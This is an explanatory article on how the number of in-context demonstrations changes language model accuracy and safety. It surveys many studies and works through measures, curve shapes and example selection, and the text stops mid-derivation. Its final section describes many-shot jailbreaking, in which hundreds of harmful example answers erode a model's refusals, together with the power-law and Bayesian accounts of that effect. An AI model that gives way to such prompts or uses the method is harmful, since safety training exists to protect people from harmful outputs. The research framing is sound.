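# When More Examples in a Prompt Hurt: How the Number of Demonstrations Changes Language Model Skill and Safety

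## What a demonstration is and how its effect is counted

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. People who want a model to do a particular job often put worked examples in the prompt before the case they care about. Each worked example, an input together with its output, is a demonstration, also called an example or a shot. Adding demonstrations usually improves the answers, but on some tasks performance peaks at a modest number of demonstrations and then declines. A prompt that contains hundreds of harmful answers can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

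Suppose a shop wants to sort its incoming messages into complaints and questions. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and the new message, and no demonstrations:

```
Sort each message as "complaint" or "question".

The kettle leaks from the base. ->
```

A two-shot prompt puts two worked cases in between:

```
Sort each message as "complaint" or "question".

My parcel arrived two weeks late. -> complaint
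Do you ship to Norway? -> question
The kettle leaks from the base. ->
```

A five-shot prompt has five:

```
Sort each message as "complaint" or "question".

My parcel arrived two weeks late. -> complaint
Do you ship to Norway? -> question
The lid was cracked when I opened the box. -> complaint
Is the blue mug dishwasher safe? -> question
Nobody answers your phone. -> complaint
The kettle leaks from the base. ->
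```

The model continues the text after the last arrow. Only two answers are valid, so an experimenter can take whichever of "complaint" and "question" the model gives the higher probability. The shot count is the number of demonstrations, here 0, 2 and 5. "Few-shot" means a handful and "many-shot" means anything from dozens to thousands, with no agreed line between them.

### In-context learning and the growth of the prompt

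The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, are set in training and stay the same across these three prompts. In-context learning is a change in behaviour that comes from the prompt alone. The usual alternative, fine-tuning, changes the weights by continuing the training on labelled examples, typically thousands or more. A fine-tuned model keeps the change, whereas the effect of a demonstration ends when the user deletes it. Despite the term "learning", *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) left open whether a model picks up a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

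"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, and few-shot prompting spread with it. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few-shot prompt. The best fine-tuned system that also answered without looking anything up had reached 60.5%. GPT-3's context window, the most text it could take in at once, was 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 demonstrations on a typical task.

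Context windows then grew about thirtyfold a year from mid-2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group. OpenAI's June 2023 models accepted between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 2 million in May 2024, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout accepted 10 million in April 2025. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 1 million for Claude Fable 5.2, a November 2026 model. A model can accept far more tokens than it uses well. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 4 Scout reaches 80% accuracy on a pair of long-context benchmarks at an input length of about 460 tokens.

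*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average demonstration takes 27.4 tokens in Banking-77, a dataset of bank customers' queries with 77 possible labels. GPT-3's context window would have held about 75 of these demonstrations, while a million-token window holds around 36,000, more than three times as many as the dataset's training set contains.

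Filling such a window costs money. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, with a 98% discount for cached text, which the provider has already processed and stored. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that computation grows with the square of the prompt's length if every test case gets its own selection of demonstrations, but only in proportion to the set's length if all cases share one cached set. Many-shot studies therefore often draw one set at random and reuse it, so an unlucky draw can affect every test case.

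### The shapes a curve can take

A shot-count curve plots a measure of behaviour against shot count. Most of the curves researchers report have one of five shapes. The accuracy percentages below are invented.

| Shape | 0 shots | 2 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 52 | 58 | 63 | 71 | 78 | 84 |
| Levelling off | 52 | 66 | 74 | 79 | 80 | 80 |
| Rising then falling | 52 | 66 | 75 | 78 | 71 | 60 |
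| Falling then rising | 70 | 61 | 64 | 72 | 80 | 83 |
| Falling throughout | 74 | 72 | 69 | 63 | 55 | 48 |

A curve is non-monotonic if it changes direction at least once. Over-prompting is a fall in task performance caused by adding examples beyond the best number, which is 20 in the "rising then falling" row. The shape of the curve can depend on the model as well as the task. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) had seven models sort the same software requirements and found every shape in the table except "falling then rising".

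On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-3's accuracy fell from 76.2% with no demonstrations to 72.5% with one, then rose to 86.4% with a few-shot prompt. Brown and colleagues suggest that models need several examples before they recognise the fill-in-the-blank pattern. But the zero-shot prompt also used a different layout from the other two, so the drop could come from the layout, the added demonstration, or both.

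The trend an experiment shows depends on which demonstration counts it tests. Golchin and colleagues tested 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 demonstrations, which suited their question about cost but would miss a peak at 5 or 20. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues tried several counts on a separate development set where the data allowed, then ran only the best one on the test set, because larger numbers were "usually but not always better". The resulting test scores would not show a decline past the best count.

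### What the measures count

Accuracy is the share of test cases that a model gets right. It overstates a model's skill when one label is much more common than the others. If 90 of 100 messages are complaints, a model that answers "complaint" every time has 90% accuracy without distinguishing complaints from other messages.

F1 is a partial remedy. For a given label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. F1 combines the two:

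F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, "complaint" has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.95, while "question" scores 0. Macro-F1, the plain average over labels, is 0.47. Weighted F1, which counts each label in proportion to its frequency, is 0.85 and mostly hides the failure on "question". Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) chose macro-F1 for the classification tasks in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* because it handles uneven classes better; Tang and colleagues reported weighted F1. Readers comparing two "F1" curves should check which kind each one shows.

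A model can also answer with a label that is not on the list. Some experimenters prevent this by allowing only valid labels as output. Bertsch and colleagues did so for their smaller models but not for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. For these two models, at least part of the gain from extra demonstrations came from fewer invalid labels.

A common measure for computer code is the share of programs that compile, meaning that the software that turns source code into a runnable program accepts them. Rafiei Oskooei, Cosdan and colleagues (2025) used it in *When Many-Shot Prompting Fails* to score translations between programming languages. They call it Pass@1, a name that elsewhere usually means passing a set of tests, and they report a stricter score for programs that also run and give the right output. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, the compile rate rose from 53.8% with no examples to a peak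 of 61.8% with 25, then was lower with 625. Over the same range, scores for textual similarity to a reference translation kept rising slightly. Many examples therefore hurt by one measure and help a little by the other, and the compile rate is the better guide for anyone who wants working software.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks at probabilities instead of finished answers. If a model gives a particular answer the probability p, then

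NLL = −ln p

and lower means more likely. A probability of 0.1% gives 6.9, 10% gives 2.3 and 50% gives 0.7. For an answer of several tokens, the values for the tokens add up. NLL can register a change that accuracy misses: an answer that goes from 0.1% to 10% has become a hundred times likelier, yet if the experimenter always takes the model's top choice, the output may be the same as before.

The usual measure in safety tests is the harmful-response rate, the share of test requests for which a judge (a person, or often another model) marks the model's answer as harmful. The rate depends on how strict the judge is and which requests the test includes.

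A claim that more examples "hurt" therefore needs a measure and a baseline. In the "rising then falling" row above, 500 examples score 18 points lower than the best number of examples but 8 points higher than none. The choice of measure can also change whether a result counts as better or worse. In many-shot jailbreaking, someone fills a prompt with examples of answers that a model's developers trained it to refuse. As the examples accumulate, the NLL of a further harmful answer falls, which is an improvement when measured as text prediction but a failure when measured by the rate of harmful responses.

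### What changes with one more example

Each added demonstration changes several things at once, and a shot-count curve shows only their combined effect. The curve therefore doesn't isolate the effect of giving the model more information.

Most obviously, a demonstration gives the model information about the task, including which inputs go with which labels, what labels exist, and what kind of text the inputs are. Min and colleagues tested these separately by corrupting one at a time in prompts of 16 demonstrations. Replacing the correct labels with random ones from the same list lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. Swapping the inputs for unrelated text lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 when the model had to produce the label itself. They also found little gain beyond eight demonstrations, and guessed that having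 more mainly helps the model learn which inputs go with which labels. Bertsch and colleagues report gains from thousands of demonstrations, which fits that guess because the gains come mostly from datasets with 50 to 151 labels, where eight demonstrations cannot show every label.

Adding demonstrations also lengthens the prompt, by an amount that depends on the dataset. In Bertsch and colleagues' data, a demonstration averages 22.7 tokens in TREC, a set of questions sorted by type, and 167.9 tokens in SAMSum, a set of dialogue summaries. A thousand demonstrations would therefore take up about 23,000 tokens with TREC and 168,000 with SAMSum. Shot count and context length are separate quantities, though most experiments raise them together.

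The mix and order of the labels also affect predictions. The five-shot prompt above contains three complaints and two questions, and it ends on a complaint. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) showed that GPT-3 models tend to predict the label that appears most often and the one that appears last. After three positive film reviews and then one negative, nearly 90% of predictions were negative. On DBPedia, a task with 14 topics, average accuracy dropped from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated the label it had been shown. Reordering the same four reviews could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. The leaking kettle is therefore a poor test of the five-shot prompt, because a model that only repeated the most common or the last label would get it right.

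The order of demonstrations still affects newer models. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, gave ten frontier models the same 25 demonstrations in four orders, and between 10% and 33% of predictions changed at least once. The effect is smaller in larger sets. In Bertsch and colleagues' tests, reshuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed less than half as many predictions as reshuffling 10. Golchin and colleagues cite that result when they call the effect of order negligible in many-shot prompts, but this is too strong, because accuracy fell by 25.7 points when Bertsch and colleagues grouped 1,169 demonstrations by label instead of shuffling them. Using an even mix of labels doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that balancing the answer letters across multiple-choice demonstrations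 can make models with fewer than a trillion weights favour certain answer positions more.

Finally, each demonstration repeats the format of one line, an arrow and one word. The first few demonstrations probably help most with this, because a sixth adds little information about the layout after the first five.

Researchers hold four views about which of these changes bends the curve. The first is that demonstrations are evidence about what comes next, and a model follows that evidence more closely as it accumulates, whether the examples are good or harmful. The second is that long prompts degrade a model's work whatever they contain. The third is that examples disturb something the model already does well without them. The fourth, sceptical view is that many of the reported peaks are artefacts of the test, caused by how the experimenters chose and ordered the examples or scored the answers.

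## How task performance changes as examples are added

In some experiments, a model does best with a modest number of demonstrations and worse with more, while in others it keeps improving through hundreds or thousands. These results rarely contradict each other directly, because the experiments differ in task, model and how the researchers chose the examples. Any explanation of why more examples can hurt has to fit both sets of results.

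### Sorting software requirements

Tang and colleagues looked for the point where extra examples start to do harm when models classify software requirements. A requirement is functional if it states what a program must do ("the system shall email a receipt") and non-functional if it states how well the program must do it ("pages shall load within two seconds"). The models had to tell the two apart and, in a harder version, sort the requirements into 12 classes, with the non-functional ones split into kinds such as security and performance.

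The team tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and four small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with eight different numbers of examples, from 0 to 160. They chose the examples in three ways. Random sampling ignores the new case. Semantic embedding turns each sentence into a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, then picks the examples closest to the new case. TF-IDF also picks the closest examples, but compares sentences by the words they share, giving more weight to rare words. With all three methods, the team took examples from each class in turn so that common classes did not crowd out rare ones. TF-IDF worked best for every model except Llama 3.2 3B.

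On PURE, the larger of two datasets, with 6,118 labelled sentences, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B performed best with roughly 5 to 20 examples, then gradually declined as more were added. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral 7B kept improving, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start. On PROMISE, the smaller dataset, Llama 3.2 3B either classified everything as functional or guessed once it had more than 20 examples. Model size alone does not predict which models decline, since GPT-4o declined while the smaller Mistral 7B kept improving.

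On the 12-class version, which used PROMISE, the two Llama models and Gemma declined more steeply. The GPT models held roughly steady, and DeepSeek-V3 was still improving from 120 to 160 examples. Mistral's weighted F1 stayed level while its macro-F1 rose and then fell, which means its late losses were mainly on the rarer classes.

The original labels in the PROMISE dataset follow an old version of ISO 25010, an international standard for software quality. When Tang and colleagues relabelled the data to match the current version, every model reached its best score with fewer examples. GPT-4o averaged 76% on the old labels and reached 90.5% on the new ones. Tang and colleagues suggest that the new labels are closer to what the models learned in training, so the models have less to learn from the examples. But the relabelling also cut the number of classes from 12 to 9, and a task with fewer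 classes needs fewer examples to cover them all.

TF-IDF selection adds the closest matches first, so examples 11 to 160 are less relevant than the first 10. The curves therefore show the combined effect of adding more examples and adding less relevant ones. They also come from a single split of the data into examples and test cases, and the paper plots the declines without giving their sizes as numbers.

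### Translating code

Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues picked their examples at random, so the examples' average relevance did not fall as more were added. They tested translation between six programming languages, with 200 programs for each of the 30 ordered pairs. Three Gemini models each translated all 6,000 programs with 0, 5, 25, 125 and 625 examples, for 90,000 translations. Prompts with 625 examples averaged about 555,000 tokens.

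The table gives their "Pass@1", which counts any translation that compiles.

| Share of translations that compile | 0 examples | 25 | 625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 53.8% | 61.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57.4% | 61.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 55.1% | 55.9% | 54.8% |

Each figure is based on 6,000 translations, so the standard error of the difference between two figures is about 0.9 points. Two models' falls of 5.4 and 3.9 points after 25 examples are far too large to be chance, though both models still did slightly better with 625 examples than with none. Flash-Lite's fall of 1.1 points could be chance, so its curve is close to flat, although the paper describes a significant decline for all three models.

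Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues also use a stricter measure, the share of programs that both compile and give the right output. For all three models, this share levels off and eventually drops below its peak, while crashes and wrong outputs become more common. They show this trend in a chart and describe it in words, but give exact counts only for 12 language pairs, added up over all models and shot counts. Success ranged from 3% for Python to Go to 23% for Go to C#. From C# to C++, 97% of translations compiled but only 22% succeeded. Most translations were therefore wrong at any shot count, and the evidence for a peak in working programs is less exact than for a peak in compiling ones.

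The compile rate also peaked early for pairs with similar syntax, such as Java and C#, where translation is easiest. Adding examples also raised the cost of one translation by Gemini 2.0 Flash, from an estimated $0.08 with 25 examples to $1.68 with 625.

*Enhancing LLM-Based Neural Network Generation* (2025) found an even earlier peak in a related task, writing code that defines new neural networks. Three examples of about 500 tokens each worked best. One reason the paper gives is that more examples left the model too little room to write a complete program. This limit would apply even if the model learned something from every example.

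### Algebra, tables and exam questions

In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning*, Fioravanti, Zavatteri and colleagues (2026) changed the rules of arithmetic so that addition comes before multiplication. Under their rule, 3 + 2 × 4 equals 20 instead of 11, so a model can't rely on the order of operations it learned in training. They tested two Gemini 2.0 models and two DeepSeek models on five sets of 200 expressions. They report that accuracy levels off near 10 examples and in most cases falls beyond 50. The claim about 50 is weakly supported, because the paper describes experiments with 0 to 50 examples and its graph shows only part of the pattern.

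The comparison of 0 and 10 examples is more reliable. On the simplest expressions, ten random examples raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 63.5% to 90.5%. They lowered the score of DeepSeek's reasoning model from 95.5% to 80.5%, though in a single run. On the set with the deepest brackets, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 14.5% without examples and 13.7% with ten. Examples helped most when the model could nearly do the task, and helped little or not at all when it could already do the task or was far from being able to.

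Performance also peaked early on tabular data. In *Summarize-Exemplify-Reflect*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) turned each row of a table into sentences ("The age is 39") and asked Mistral 7B to predict, for instance, whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Averaged over nine datasets, performance improved up to 16 examples and then gradually declined under all four prompting methods they compared. It declined less with methods that also gave the model written rules summarised from the data. The researchers suspect that a model given many rows fits those rows instead of the general pattern.

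This curve covers a narrow range because the experimenters had only 32 labelled rows. Their own method also starts with the rows that a conventional classifier finds easiest, so a longer prompt contains more examples and the added ones are harder.

*Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (Honda, Murakami and Zhang, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 on tasks that current models already know well. The prompts contained up to 400 worked examples for two mathematics tests, MATH500 and GSM8K, and up to 250 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Performance did not improve on any of the three, and the large prompts did worse than the small ones. Honda and colleagues read the outputs and found that the model broke the required answer format more often with many examples, so some of the lost marks may reflect badly formatted answers to problems it had solved.

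In a repeat of the test with Gemini 1.5 Pro, going from 8 examples to the full set lowered the MATH500 score from 86.3% to 82.3%, raised GSM8K from 94.5% to 95.1% and lowered GPQA from 57.1% to 56.7%. The only sizeable change, on MATH500, amounts to about four of the test's 100 problems.

Honda and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles such as sorting words or naming a shape from its drawing instructions. They kept the eight puzzles on which the full set of 100 or 150 examples beat 8 examples by more than one percentage point. The average score on these rose from 87.1% to 91.0%. Because they selected the puzzles for showing a gain, the average doesn't show how often many examples help, but it does show that GPT-4.1 can benefit from more than a hundred examples on some tasks.

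### Where performance keeps rising

In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) used nine datasets. In four, the model picks from a list of options. In the other five, which they call open-ended, it writes a longer answer, such as a command-line instruction or a database query. Performance on the open-ended tasks tended to keep improving up to 128 randomly chosen examples. They then tested Qwen2.5-72B on four datasets with up to 1,024 examples.

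| Dataset | Task | Score with 128 examples | Score with 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 61.6% | 55.1% |
| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest ending to a passage | 86.6% | 77.6% |
| Break | Split a question into steps | 36.7% | 42.1% |
| SMCalFlow | Turn a calendar request into code | 38.2% | 52.7% |

These scores are averages over several random draws of examples, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.8 points, so chance in the draw does not explain the changes. The comparison is unusually well controlled, because the same model, example counts and selection method produced gains on some tasks and losses on others. Prompt length does not distinguish the tasks that improved from those that got worse either. At each dataset's average example length, 1,024 MNLI examples take about 44,000 tokens and 1,024 SMCalFlow examples take about 55,000,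 yet performance rose 14 points on SMCalFlow and fell 6 on MNLI. Zhang and colleagues suggest that longer answers give a model more to learn from.

The other well-supported gain is on tasks with many labels. Most of the gains that Bertsch and colleagues saw from thousands of examples came from such tasks. In later work, Golchin and colleagues used a version of TREC with 50 question types and found that accuracy was still rising as they went from 150 to 200 random examples, the most they tried. Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, gave Llama 3.1 8B increasing numbers of examples from Banking77, a set of bank customers' queries with 77 labels. Accuracy rose until the prompt held about 50 to 70 examples per label, or 3,850 to 5,390 in total, and then levelled off.

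Llama 3.3 70B did better than the 8B model at small and moderate example counts, but its performance dropped at the largest. Upasani and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of "over-conditioning", meaning that the examples constrain the model too strongly. Both the levelling-off and the drop may also be partly due to prompts that were too long for the models. Bertsch and colleagues measured 27.4 tokens per example for this dataset, so 5,390 examples would take about 148,000 tokens, more than the 128,000 that the Llama models accept.

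*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that performance improved steadily as examples were added on classification tasks with few labels as well as many. Performance can also peak late. *AdapShot* (2026) tested counts from 0 to 1,024 and found that Qwen2.5-7B did best on most tasks with 256 to 512 examples. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, the model peaked at 78% with 256 examples and then gradually declined. An experiment that stopped at 200 could have missed that decline. The number of examples made little difference to Llama 3.1 8B on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, where it stayed between 50% and 60% throughout.

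### Worked reasoning and newer models

A demonstration can show the working, which researchers call a chain of thought, as well as the answer. These examples are long. One of Chung and colleagues' geometry examples can take about 30 times as many tokens as a Banking77 query, so they stopped at 128 examples.

Chung and colleagues found that the effect of adding worked examples depended more on whether a model was trained to reason at length before answering than on its size. Models without this training became erratic on mathematics and detective stories, and often got worse. Even Llama 3.3 70B declined on mathematics. Models with the training, including DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 family, mostly improved. Qwen3-14B's geometry score rose from 66.2% to 73.1% as the number of examples increased from 16 to 128, and its reasoning became 24% shorter.

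Chung and colleagues take this as evidence that a model needs to reason at length to learn from long examples. To support this, they switched off Qwen3-14B's reasoning with 128 examples in the prompt, and its geometry score dropped to 65.8%. But switching off reasoning might lower the score just as much with no examples, so this test does not show that the model needs reasoning to learn from the examples.

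Other results only partly fit the split. Llama 3.3 70B, which lacks the reasoning training, peaked at four worked examples on GPQA in Upasani and colleagues' tests. But DeepSeek's reasoning model went against the split, losing 15 points on simple algebra when given ten worked examples. *Absurd World* (2026) also reports losses on reasoning puzzles set in worlds with altered rules. DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% without examples and 88% to 98% with a few, depending on the rules. Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped from 89% to 67% under one set of rules, while Qwen2.5-72B stayed nearly perfect.

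With small numbers of examples, results from 2026 vary from model to model:

- *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) compared 0, 4 and 12 examples in sorting patients' messages by urgency. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved at each step and Qwen3-8B did best with 4. Llama 3.1 8B got worse with 4 and then did best with 12.
- *TextReasoningBench* (2026) compared 0 and 4 examples in text classification. GPT-5.2 typically gained 1% to 3%. Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10%, but it lost about 4% on TREC when it answered without written reasoning.
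- Llama 3.3 70B's score dropped sharply at low counts and then partly recovered, according to *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), a study of news classification.

GPT-5.2, the newest large model in these comparisons, was given only four examples. The studies described here that used more than a hundred examples tested models released in 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how 500 examples would affect a frontier model from late 2026 on a task it already does well.

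### Choosing the examples and their number

The choice of examples can change a result as much as the number. The gradient-matching method shows this most clearly. Zhang and colleagues start with a small model and train a short list of numbers that stands in for the demonstrations in its prompt. For each candidate example they record the gradient, the direction in which that example would push those numbers, at several stages of the training. If g(T) is the average gradient over the whole training set T, they look for a set S of n examples that minimises

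‖ g(T) − g(S) ‖

so that the chosen few push the model in nearly the same direction as the full set. Checking every possible set would take too long, so they add the best available example one at a time and then try swaps.

With 128 examples, choosing them by this method instead of at random raised the average score over nine datasets from 54.0% to 58.9% for Llama 3 70B, and from 53.2% to 58.1% for Qwen2.5-72B. The gain was much larger on MNLI, where Qwen2.5-72B scored 61.6% with 128 random examples and 77.3% with 128 chosen ones. Its score fell to 58.9% with 1,024 chosen examples, so better selection did not prevent the decline on MNLI as examples were added.

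Picking the examples most similar to the new case helps mainly when there are few of them. On Golchin and colleagues' 50-label task, similarity selection hardly improved after 50 examples, while random selection kept narrowing the gap. In Upasani and colleagues' Banking77 tests, similarity selection worked best with 77 total examples and got worse as more were added, because near-duplicates reduced variety. When the examples include worked reasoning, choosing similar ones can hurt performance no matter how many are used. Chung and colleagues found that the most similar questions made worse examples than the least similar ones. They note that two problems can look alike but need different methods.

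Golchin and colleagues propose a compromise that combines 20 examples similar to the new case with a larger fixed set that the provider can cache. In their tests, this matched or beat the best alternative at as little as a tenth of the cost.

Fioravanti and colleagues choose examples by giving the model practice problems and adding each one it gets wrong, with a worked solution, to the prompt. Ten examples chosen this way from the simplest expressions brought DeepSeek's reasoning model back from 80.5% to 96.0% on those expressions. Its 15-point loss therefore came from the particular examples it saw rather than the number of examples. On a harder set, the same method reached 87.0%, compared with 66.5% with random examples and 67.5% with none. As before, these results come from single runs.

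The order of worked examples also seems to matter more as their number grows, whereas in classification it matters less. Chung and colleagues shuffled the same examples five times and found that accuracy varied more across the orderings when there were more examples. Arranging 64 examples so that each led smoothly into the next improved performance on a mathematics task by up to 5.4 points.

Honda and colleagues replace most of the examples with a cheat sheet, a page of notes that the model writes after reading the full set once. Later prompts contain the notes and two examples. On the eight selected puzzles, this method scored 90.0% with about 2,000 tokens, compared with 91.0% for the full set with about 42,000. On two of the three tests where many examples had failed to help Gemini 1.5 Pro, the notes did clearly better, scoring 88.0% against 82.3% on MATH500 and 60.4% against 56.7% on GPQA.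 The examples evidently contained useful information that the model could not extract when given all of them at once. Length can also do harm by itself, according to *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), in which padded prompts helped at first and then did worse than prompts with no examples.

No study offers a formula for the best number of examples. Tang and colleagues plot each model's performance against the number of examples and find the peak, while *AdapShot* adapts the number instead of fixing it in advance. Honda and colleagues recommend a trial on a small part of the data because they know of no precise way to predict which tasks will benefit from many examples. Such a trial takes little compute compared with running every case through a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens.

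### Which tasks gain and which lose

Adding examples helps most reliably when they contain something the model could not have known, such as the labels a particular bank uses for its queries or the notation of a particular calendar program. Each new example can show a label or construction that the earlier ones left out, which helps explain why performance on these tasks keeps improving over so many examples. Upasani and colleagues also saw consistent gains in extracting facts from documents, where the required output has a fixed form.

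"Open-ended" is a poor name for this feature. Zhang and colleagues' open-ended tasks kept improving as examples were added, but machine translation, which Upasani and colleagues also call open-ended, improved only a little. How familiar models are with the output distinguishes the two results better than the length or freedom of the answer does, since their training data includes a great deal of translation and very little SMCalFlow code.

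Adding examples most often lowers performance when a model already does the task well with few or no examples, as with school mathematics, the altered-world puzzles and, for DeepSeek's reasoning model, the simplest algebra. Performance also often drops when each example is long, or when a model without reasoning training gets many worked solutions. Small models have some of the steepest drops, although Mistral 7B did not decline on PURE.

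These features overlap too much to tell which of them causes the losses. Mathematics examples, for instance, tend to be long, contain reasoning and cover familiar material. There are also exceptions to the pattern. Tang and colleagues' 12-class task had more labels than their two-class task, which should have favoured more examples, yet the small models' scores dropped more on it. Qwen2.5-72B got only 61.6% on MNLI with 128 random examples, which left plenty of room to improve, but it scored lower with 1,024. Code translation fits the pattern least well. The Gemini models failed at most of it and every example showed them a correct translation, yet two of the three did worse with 625 examples than with 25.

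## The view that examples are evidence the model follows

A language model is trained on many kinds of text, such as film reviews, exam answers, program code and arguments between strangers. To predict the next word well, it has to infer what kind of text it has been given, because the most likely next word usually differs between, say, a film review and a program. On the first of the four views, the model uses demonstrations in the same way, as evidence about what sort of output comes next. As more examples are added, its output moves steadily towards what they show.

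This process works the same way whether the examples are good or bad. Fifty bank queries with correct labels are evidence that the next query should get the same kind of label, and fifty harmful answers are evidence that the next answer will be harmful too. Safety training makes harmful answers unlikely at the start, but enough examples can outweigh it. If the view is right, one mechanism explains both why examples improve a model's skill and why they can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. The view also predicts the shape of the curve and how many more examples a given defence will withstand, so researchers can test it against measurements.

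### Harmful answers after hundreds of examples

The main evidence comes from *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024), which measured how models released in 2023 responded to a harmful request as the number of harmful examples before it increased. On Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model, 5 examples had no effect, but 256 consistently led to harmful responses across requests involving violence and hate, deception, discrimination and regulated content. The harmful-response rate had not levelled off even with the longest prompts, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens.

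A second test used yes/no questions about malign personality traits such as psychopathy, which made it easy to compare Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. About 128 examples were enough to make all five answer as if they had the trait. Some of the team also repeated the harmful-request tests on HarmBench, a public set of such requests, using separately written code, and got consistent results.

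The behaviour spread further when the examples were more varied. Examples of discrimination alone did not make Claude 2.0 comply with requests for deception, but a wider range of examples made it comply even in categories they did not include. The evidence view would predict this, since examples from one category support only a narrow conclusion about what comes next. In-context emergent misalignment, in which a narrow set of bad examples leads to bad answers on unrelated questions, is harder to explain on this view.

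### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that the average negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer follows a simple formula. If n is the number of examples, then

NLL = C × n^(−α) + K

C sets how unlikely the answer is when there are few examples. The exponent α sets how quickly the NLL falls as examples accumulate, and K is the floor the NLL approaches. If C is 10, α is 0.5 and K is 0, the NLL is 10 divided by the square root of n.

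| Examples | NLL | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.47 | 1% |
| 20 | 2.24 | 11% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.63 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 73% |

The change is gradual, but an experimenter who looked only at the model's top choice would see no effect at 5 or 20 examples and a success at 256. A gradual change inside the model could therefore explain the contrast on Claude 2.0.

These invented numbers suit a one-word answer. The insults in Anil and colleagues' tests were whole sentences with NLLs of around 100 or more, so the probability of any particular insult stayed tiny however many examples the prompt held. The harmful-response rate can still be high because it counts every harmful answer the model might give. The law describes the trend in the probability of a particular answer, and the harmful-response rate has to be measured separately.

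When K is 0, taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line:

ln NLL = ln C − α × ln n

Anil and colleagues call ln C the intercept and describe α as the speed of in-context learning. The results for all five models followed such a line once the prompt contained enough examples.

The same formula fitted six harmless tasks, including trivia, logic and common-sense questions. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning have related mechanisms. They also analysed induction heads, which are model components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. They showed that two simplified versions of these heads would produce power laws, but did not check whether either version operates in the models they tested.

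A shared curve is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because many unrelated processes produce power laws. The harmless tasks were also scored by NLL, which can improve while accuracy does not, so these results don't contradict the experiments in which accuracy peaked and then fell.

Anil and colleagues also compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. On many tasks the larger models had a larger α, meaning that they learned faster from examples and so needed fewer harmful ones to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. But larger models don't always gain more skill from extra examples. In Upasani and colleagues' tests, the larger Llama model was the one that got worse at the highest counts.

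### Deriving the curve from Bayes' rule

The power law describes the curve but doesn't explain it. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives a curve from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities given new evidence.

Suppose a model has several candidate tasks, where a "task" is any pattern of behaviour, such as answering harmful requests or refusing them. Each task m has a prior weight, ρ(m), before the model sees any examples. To keep the algebra simple, Arora and colleagues assume that all the examples are identical. P(m) is the probability of that example under task m.

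If the examples are independent, the probability that task m would produce n of them in a row is

P(m)^n

Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior and divides by the total over all tasks, so that the weights still add up to 1. After n examples, the weight of task m is

w(m) = ρ(m) × P(m)^n / Σ ρ(j) × P(j)^n

where Σ means the sum over every task j. The probability that the next output matches the examples is the average of the P(m), weighted by w(m):

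p(n) = Σ ρ(m) × P(m)^(n+1) / Σ ρ(m) × P(m)^n

This is the Bayesian law. Real examples vary in length and in how informative they are, so Arora and colleagues fit the law to real data by multiplying n by a constant they call the efficiency of in-context learning.

With only two tasks, the law is easier to follow as odds. Each example multiplies the odds in favour of the demonstrated task by the same ratio, r, which is the probability that this task gives the example divided by the probability that the other task gives it:

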